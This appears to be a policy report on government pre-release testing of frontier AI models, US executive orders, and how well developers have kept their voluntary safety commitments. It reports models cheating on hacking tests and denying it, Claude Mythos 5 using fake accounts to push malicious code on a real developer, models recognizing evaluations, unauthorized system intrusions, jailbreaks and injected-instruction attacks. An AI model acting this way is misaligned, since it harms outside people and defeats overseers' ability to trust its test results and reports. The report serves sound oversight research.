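The first published tests are now useful mainly as an example of what a government can disclose. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model. The American testers also bypassed Claude's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. UK AISI published the o1 results on 18 December 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, which was too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt it on the first day.

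UK AISI has since published much more, including its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of results. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about one time in ten at the start of 2024 and about half the time by late 2025. The length of the tasks they could complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. Success on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Newer models have surpassed these scores, but no single company could have produced the comparison, because it required running the same tests on competitors' models over two years.

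According to the report, UK AISI also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it tested, but some systems took much more effort to break than others. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to break the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Reporting only that testers had broken both models would have hidden this forty-fold improvement.

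The newer British results are more about conduct than ability. In July 2026, UK AISI examined whether models cheat on hacking tasks by reaching the goal in a way the task does not allow. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models tested did so, and that most did not acknowledge it when the testers asked. If a model cheats by finding the answer online, its score overstates its skill at breaking into a computer, and a tester who sees only the score will not notice. CAISI has also published research on this problem.

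UK AISI's best-known result came by accident. On 4 August 2026 it reported that models had acted against real people and organizations during a routine test. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI models were involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test's design. The testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had switched off the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general products and deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected people outside the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it set up fake accounts and used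 them to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

The testers had removed protections that customers cannot remove, so the one-in-five rate does not estimate what customers would see. Anthropic had also launched Mythos 5 in June, so this was not clearly a pre-release test. The test does show how far the model would go when nothing stopped it, which the developer's summary of its own tests had not conveyed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that the company had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models. The British test added evidence of how often the behaviour occurred and whom it harmed. Anthropic changed its security and training practices that month in response to this test and to three incidents of its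 own.

### Why so little comes from the American side

By contrast, the o1 report is the last one on an American company's unreleased model in NIST's list of CAISI publications since 2024. The later assessments of named models cover DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, all Chinese. In September 2025, for example, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreaking method, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

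These results are useful, but CAISI needed no agreement to get most of them, because DeepSeek lets the public download its models. The public therefore knows more about CAISI's tests of Chinese models than about its tests of models from the American companies that gave it early access.

A policy may explain this. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report in June 2026 that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August. NIST's list does not fully support these accounts. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British in July. The list also includes a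 later assessment of GLM-5.3 and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027. If the administration did give such an order, the order either exempted Chinese models or did not last.

The centre is also short of money and leadership. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The $10 million is a third less than the Institute for Progress had estimated, and the think tank believed CAISI needed close to the British budget of around $80 million.

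In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

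Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others expect that closeness to the president will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. Both could be right. Outsiders would have trouble detecting interference as long as the centre does not publish its tests of American models, so even people who trust the present staff have a reason to care about publication.

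### What a reader of the company's own report misses

The ChatGPT Agent case shows what testers can learn by running a system. Testers can also learn from material that a company leaves out of its public documents, which the nonprofit evaluator METR has had access to several times in 2026. METR is not a government body, but like government officials, it has to decide how far to trust a developer's account.

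Its October 2026 review examined the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, where Anthropic's models might act on aims the company did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, had argued that this risk was low. It based this on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

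They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the safeguards and training, on which Anthropic also relied. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

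Why the risk is low matters more here than the finding that it is low. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, a more capable model under the same monitoring may also be safe. But if the risk is low because the models have limited ability, the finding stops being reassuring as they improve. A reader of the public version could have concluded that monitoring was the reason, and the passages that would have corrected this were among those removed.

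Jurkovic and colleagues read a document for this review without running the models, and describe their work as relatively lightweight. The episode therefore supports showing somebody the full text, which a reporting law could also require, but it is little evidence for the value of running tests. The reviewers' independence was also limited, because Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But readers know this only because the review was published, and they would not have known about a review that a company had vetoed.

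METR has since had better terms. In November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI systems could speed up AI research itself. METR received a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact information that was not public, but METR could disclose that material was missing and whether any finding depended on it. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, and also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. No equivalent statement of terms exists for CAISI's agreements, so nobody outside them knows what control a developer has over the centre's findings.

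Reviews of this kind can also improve the report under review. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. Anthropic had also revised a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. It completed one version on 11 February and sent a revised one on 3 March, while METR (2026) was still examining the report with the help of unpublished material.

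### Short windows

A tester has the finished model only for the short time between the end of training and the launch, which can be up to 30 days under the June 2026 order. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives an idea of the pace. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the download as a future event, so the two agencies had at most eleven days to test the model and write up the results. Their preliminary finding was that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking.

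A short test can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a tester gets a working attack on the second day, the model can produce one, but a tester who goes a week without an attack may only have lacked time or the right idea. Going by the British figures on jailbreaks, someone who gave up after six hours would have broken the earlier of the two models within minutes but reported the later one as secure, when another hour or so would have been enough to break it too.

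Long relationships make up for some of this. UK AISI had spent months working on OpenAI's biological safeguards by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it did not have to start from scratch with the final version. That may be the best practical argument for standing agreements over negotiating before each launch. Earlier work helps less with assessing a model's abilities, because a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could.

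### Models that recognize a test

A test of a model's conduct is useful only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. Models increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being evaluated, and Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. After the August incident, Anthropic and UK AISI both examined how newer models behaved in similar conditions. According to XenoSpectrum, they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that its successors behaved better, but disagreed about whether training had improved the newer models or the models had recognized the evaluation.

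The two explanations predict the same result in the laboratory but different results outside it. Good behaviour that comes from better training should carry over, at least in part, to a customer's computers, while good behaviour that depends on recognizing a test would disappear there. Access to a model's reasoning helps a little, because testers can look for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognize a test without writing anything down.

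The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but the August incident has made that harder. UK AISI had connected the models to the internet because a real attacker would have that connection too. After the incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had reassessed how it designs tests and could resume most of its work, with tighter limits on internet access and staff or software watching each test as it runs. These precautions protect the public, but a closed network with a few imitation websites is less realistic than the internet, so a capable model is more likely to notice that it is being tested.

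## How did US policy move from required reports to optional access?

Donald Trump campaigned on a promise to repeal Biden's AI order, and he did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, he used Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. That order did not replace the reporting requirement. The requirement's legal basis, section 705 of the Defense Production Act, remained in force because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. A later president could try to use section 705 to require the same reports without going back to Congress.

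Federal officials still had CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, plus whatever developers chose to publish. The administration's main statement of AI policy, America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, built on these voluntary arrangements. Most of the plan fits the deregulatory, "innovation first" approach that the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) sees in it, but it also recommended that the government evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks, with CAISI leading the work in partnership with developers. Because developers can decline a partnership, optional government testing was already Trump's policy nearly a year before he signed an order about it.

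### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from public release. The company feared people would misuse the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, as Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports.

According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the NSA and CAISI had the model by the end of the month, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, did not. The White House was still negotiating. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering a competing product, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to federal, state and foreign governments.

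Anthropic had judged its own model too dangerous to sell openly, and officials had no settled procedure for checking that judgement or for deciding which agencies needed the model first. They were also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year because the company would not drop certain limits on military use of its models.

There is strong evidence connecting the June order to Mythos, although the order does not mention the model. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* identifies Mythos as the order's trigger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and an opponent of the draft order, blamed the new scrutiny on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (quoted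 in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The order's content also supports the connection, since its test for a dangerous model concerns only hacking.

On 5 May CAISI announced its three new testing agreements, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on speed. Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were competing to run the tests. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the administration seemed to prefer the intelligence agencies.

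### The draft that Trump shelved

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way. Sacks had lobbied him shortly before. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which relayed reporting by Politico, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. Politico also heard another explanation, that several chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies.

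Other people close to Trump wanted him to go further. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to him in favour of mandatory testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed.

Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the draft but acknowledged several drawbacks. Developers that took part would release their models later than those that did not. Officials who helped choose a model's early users could favour some firms over others. CAISI might also lack enough staff for the testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who counted six model releases in one three-month period. At that rate, if every developer used the full 90 days allowed by the draft, testers would be working on about six models at any time. With a 30-day window, they would be working on about two at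 a time but would have a third as long for each.

The two authors accepted these drawbacks because they thought the alternative was worse. Without a settled process, they argued, the government would still seek access to models, but through back channels and on terms that varied by case. After a serious incident, it would improvise and probably overreach.

Events in June gave them some support. On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market before the promised framework was written. But Trump had already signed the order, and nothing in it would have stopped the department from doing so. The episode is therefore good evidence that officials were improvising, but weaker evidence that this order could have prevented it.

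Trump signed the final version on 2 June without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. The signed text differs from the leaked draft mainly in the length of the access window, which fell from 90 days to 30. The other edits are small, such as naming the commerce secretary alongside the director of NIST.

The shorter window addresses the complaint about delay but not the fear that the scheme would become compulsory, since the draft already contained the same sentence against mandatory licensing. A developer could also have declined to give 90 days, or offered only ten. The length of the window matters most to a company that expects pressure to use all of it, so the bargaining over the number suggests that the industry expected such pressure.

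### Section 3, clause by clause

Most of the order is about protecting the government's own systems. It calls for stronger defences on federal networks, more cybersecurity hiring, and a clearinghouse led by the Treasury to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches distributed. The provisions on frontier models are all in section 3, which takes up less than a page of the Federal Register.

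The section required three officials to build a test and design a framework within 60 days (by 1 August): the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through CISA. They had to consult several others, including the commerce secretary acting through NIST. NIST is CAISI's parent agency, so it has a consulting role in a programme that resembles CAISI's own work.

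Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests for scoring and comparing models, that covers "advanced cyber capabilities". They must also choose the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its own model scored. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised this provision in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), alongside the reported halt to CAISI's publications.

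The next sentence of section 3(a) assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Grammatically, the phrase refers to the choice of threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists and Defense One both take it to cover the designation of individual models as well. That is the natural reading, because no other sentence in the order assigns those decisions to anyone.

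A developer cannot opt out of the label. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA decides whether the label applies using a benchmark the company can neither see nor contest, and that the company chooses only whether to hand over access. He is right about the text, but the practical effect is smaller before release because the NSA can't run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless somebody gives it the model. Once the model is on sale, the NSA can test it like any other customer.

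The label itself imposes no duty on the developer, but customers, insurers or other agencies could treat a covered model as hazardous. The order gives a company that disagrees with the label no way to appeal, and Section 5 states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

The agencies must design the framework together with developers. Under section 3(b)(i), it must let a developer ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation, because the threshold is secret and the developer cannot work this out for itself.

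Under section 3(b)(ii) of the order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports, including O'Brien's, often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the release to partners can come well before the public one. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, government access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public launch. The order does not explain how to count the days for a developer that skips the partner stage.

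The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, and it does not specify what officials will do with the model during that time. It does require rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These rules protect the developer, whose model may be worth billions. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding such material could become targets for attackers. It also expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. Officials could then obtain voluntarily some of the information that the 2023 order required companies to report.

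Under section 3(b)(iii), a developer may work with the government to select trusted partners, the organizations that get a covered model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which suggests who might benefit. But the order contains no criteria for trusted partners and does not specify what happens if the developer and the government disagree about one.

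Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read to authorize a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls imposed on Anthropic ten days later a stark contradiction of this provision. That is a reasonable political complaint, but the provision limits only the powers officials can derive from section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws, such as export control.

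The president's instructions in section 3 bind officials, who "shall" build the benchmark and design the framework. Developers "would be able to" use the framework, but they break no rule if they ignore it.

### The two orders compared

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is commanded** | The Commerce Department, which had to require reports from companies | Federal agencies only; developers may decline |
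| **Trigger** | Training computation above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences), or a very large computing cluster | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| **Results or access** | Results of tests the company had run, plus training plans and the security of model weights; no access to the model | Access to the model itself; no duty to hand over test results |
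| **Risks covered** | Biological weapons, hacking, influence on real or virtual events, self-replication | Hacking |
| **Timing** | Ongoing, with quarterly notices under the proposed rule; no link to release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| **Secrecy** | Public thresholds; confidential company filings | Classified benchmark and threshold; unpublished framework |
| **Penalty** | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, under the Defense Production Act | None |

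Developers that join the 2026 scheme give the government more than the 2023 order required, because officials can run the models themselves. But participation is optional, and the government gets nothing from developers that decline, whereas the 2023 order required reports from every company above the threshold. The Congressional Research Service says the 2026 scheme could have gaps if major developers decline, if agencies define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find a problem.

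The policy also covers a narrower range of dangers than before. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models act in accordance with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. A model that could guide someone through making a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The new scheme adds nothing on biological risks, though CAISI can still test for them under its own agreements.

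It is also unclear how much the order adds on hacking. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, notes that most of the major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. On that view, the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies. That is right about which companies take part, but the order's secret threshold and the joint choice of early users go beyond anything in CAISI's published announcements.

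### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. The official would not describe its contents, say who had seen it or give a starting date, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also confirmed that the text was final but gave no details.

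White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, while smaller laboratories that had not attended complained that they did not know the rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the White House did not intend to publish the framework.

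The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. It doesn't require the framework to be published, and the White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" a document to everyone. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer that knew the exact tests could tune a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities Washington fears most. It is harder to see what an attacker would gain from the rules on confidentiality or choosing partners, which are ordinary administrative terms. Keeping those rules private mostly hurts companies outside the process, which can't prepare for a scheme they haven't read.

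One rule did become public. In August the White House told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that on the same day Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference that he wanted American open-source models to become the world's preferred choice.

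The exclusion is convenient for companies that release models this way, but it leaves a large gap in testing. If testers find a serious problem in a closed model after launch, the developer can fix it or switch the model off. A developer that has published its weights can't recall the copies, so testing can prevent harm only before release. CAISI can examine open-weight models after release, as it has done with Chinese ones, but by then anyone can use them.

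On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had yet to release the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still secret on 13 October. There are no reports that the White House has published it since. *The Many Open Questions* also listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters particularly to Britain, whose institute has relied on early access to the same American models.

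It is also not publicly known which developers or models have gone through the programme. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that his agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the frontier companies. He did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system. Defense One pointed out that his remarks did not establish that the programme was operating.

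On 26 June, more than five weeks before the framework was ready, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the administration's request. The company objected, saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The case shows how the administration dealt with one developer before it had written any rules, and the rules may now provide for something different.

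### The case for a voluntary scheme, and the question of who checks the NSA

The order's first section gives the administration's reasons. It credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and the government's refusal to burden it with regulation, and it presents cooperation as the way to get the most secure technology into use quickly. Trump's worry about China supports the same argument, since a required review would delay American companies but not their Chinese competitors. On 29 September, when the White House unveiled a further AI order and an accord with developers, the vice president repeated the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

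Voluntary testing also had a legal advantage. Critics had objected that the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's reporting requirement, did not cover AI safety. Voluntary testing did not need a law requiring developers to submit models, which Congress had not passed. It could also start immediately if companies agreed, and the largest ones had already agreed to something similar with CAISI.

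In an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu would keep the scheme voluntary but objects to the NSA director both setting the standard and applying it. A benchmark may contain puzzles that are easier than real attacks, or miss a skill that only newer models have. If the people who wrote the benchmark also judge the results, they will mistake a model the benchmark failed to catch for one that passed.

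The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, though Liu's argument does not depend on it. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national-security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the NSA was already using a version of Mythos experimentally, partly to assess how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. The agency therefore must assess the danger of a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, but would also like to use it as a tool. Kosiba could want access to every model for either purpose.

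Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national-security centre or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that adding an assessor would take time and resources, but she thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

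Those contracts are also the proposal's weak point. The centres would be independent of the developers, but they would be checking the work of the NSA, which is part of their main customer, the Defense Department. They could still catch technical mistakes, which is most of what Liu asks of them, but they would be less able to resist if the NSA wanted a particular answer.

Under her other proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organization performs. This would require no classified work. A regional power company that was refused early access to a model could then see which requirement it didn't meet.

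## Have developers kept their voluntary promises?

The June 2026 scheme depends on developers doing what they agreed to do. They have made similar agreements with governments since July 2023, and their record of keeping them is mixed. That record is also hard to judge, because many of the promises are worded too loosely for anyone to prove a breach.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment was to have staff and outsiders red-team new models for dangers such as hacking ability and help with biological or nuclear weapons. The second was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around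 safeguards. Others dealt with protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated images and sound, and publishing reports on what models can do and how the company tested them.

No company promised to let a government test its models, and the commitments did not cover every model. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already released, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Taken literally, this meant a company that trailed the leaders could keep releasing models that its promise never covered. The September text instead applied to models more powerful than the same company's previous best.

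In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

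The Seoul text was much weaker on outside testing. Companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", including evaluations by their home governments. A company could decide that no outside evaluation was appropriate and still keep the promise. One reader commenting on the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* called the language "quite soft". A commenter from SecureBio, which wanted to test unreleased models for biological risks, wrote that without a government mandate it was up to each company to arrange such tests.

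### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence that the answer was yes.

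The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scoring zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. Only the lower figure can be right, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three criteria. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent, with eight scoring zero.

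Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The other 14 companies had made the same promise to the White House but had published no evidence of giving officials non-public information. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies with evidence of red-teaming for every danger on the White House list.

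The 53 percent average is an unreliable measure of how many promises companies kept. Only the public reporting commitment, one of eight, required them to publish information, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose this scored zero without breaking its word. Some of the scoring was also generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

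A high score does not prove that the promise changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, describing what they have done to keep it and what they would have done anyway.

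The study stops at December 2024, and the leading developers have since replaced all the models it scored. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 report card graded companies on a broader set of safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI and Meta got Ds. These grades reflect the institute's own view of good practice, so a company could get a D without breaking any promise.

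### Access before release

The British government had trouble early on with a loosely worded promise. At its AI summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most had still not given the British institute this access, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

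The companies had fallen short of Sunak's announcement, but the summit's published statement was weaker. It recorded that governments and companies both had a role in testing, but specified no models, dates or minimum period of access. Whether the companies broke a promise depends on which of the two they had agreed to.

Access had improved by October, when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Neither the White House nor the Seoul texts required this much access. But granting it did not commit Anthropic to doing the same for later models, and by September 2026 the British institute was again unsure whether it would get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Refusing access would not break the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to consider government evaluations only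 "as appropriate".

### Late and missing safety reports

The White House commitments called for a public report on every significant new model but set no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. In August, Time reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

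Each company had an argument that it had kept to the text of its promise. But because of Google's delay, people used the model for three weeks before they could read about its risks, and under OpenAI's argument, the developer could decide for itself which models the promise covered.

xAI's case is clearer. It met the Seoul deadline of February 2025 only with a draft of its safety framework, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the new version in August. In July it had also released its model Grok 4 without a safety report, which followed in August too. xAI plainly broke its promise on the framework, and outsiders could establish this because the company had named both a document and a date.

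### Launches that companies delayed or limited

Companies have also held models back when no law required it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". These decisions had a commercial cost, so they are better evidence of restraint than a published policy. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June is weaker evidence, because the administration had asked for it.

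There is also evidence that OpenAI rushed its testing. Earlier in 2026, its autonomous systems hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the attack and that the company ignored them. According to company emails, executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks.

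Promises to test models before release would not have prevented the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that it arose much earlier in development, before a test of the finished model could have caught it. A model may do harm while staff are still using it inside the company, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo, a safety organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted evaluators to work inside companies during development. It was trying to become such an evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing holds regardless.

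### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a new set of promises at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its published title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

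1. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
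4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from these teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first point responds to the year's incidents. By then Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord covers training as well as release. But its third point is about auditing the company's controls, so it does not require a company to let anyone test the model itself. The four points also do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings or hold back a model after a bad audit.

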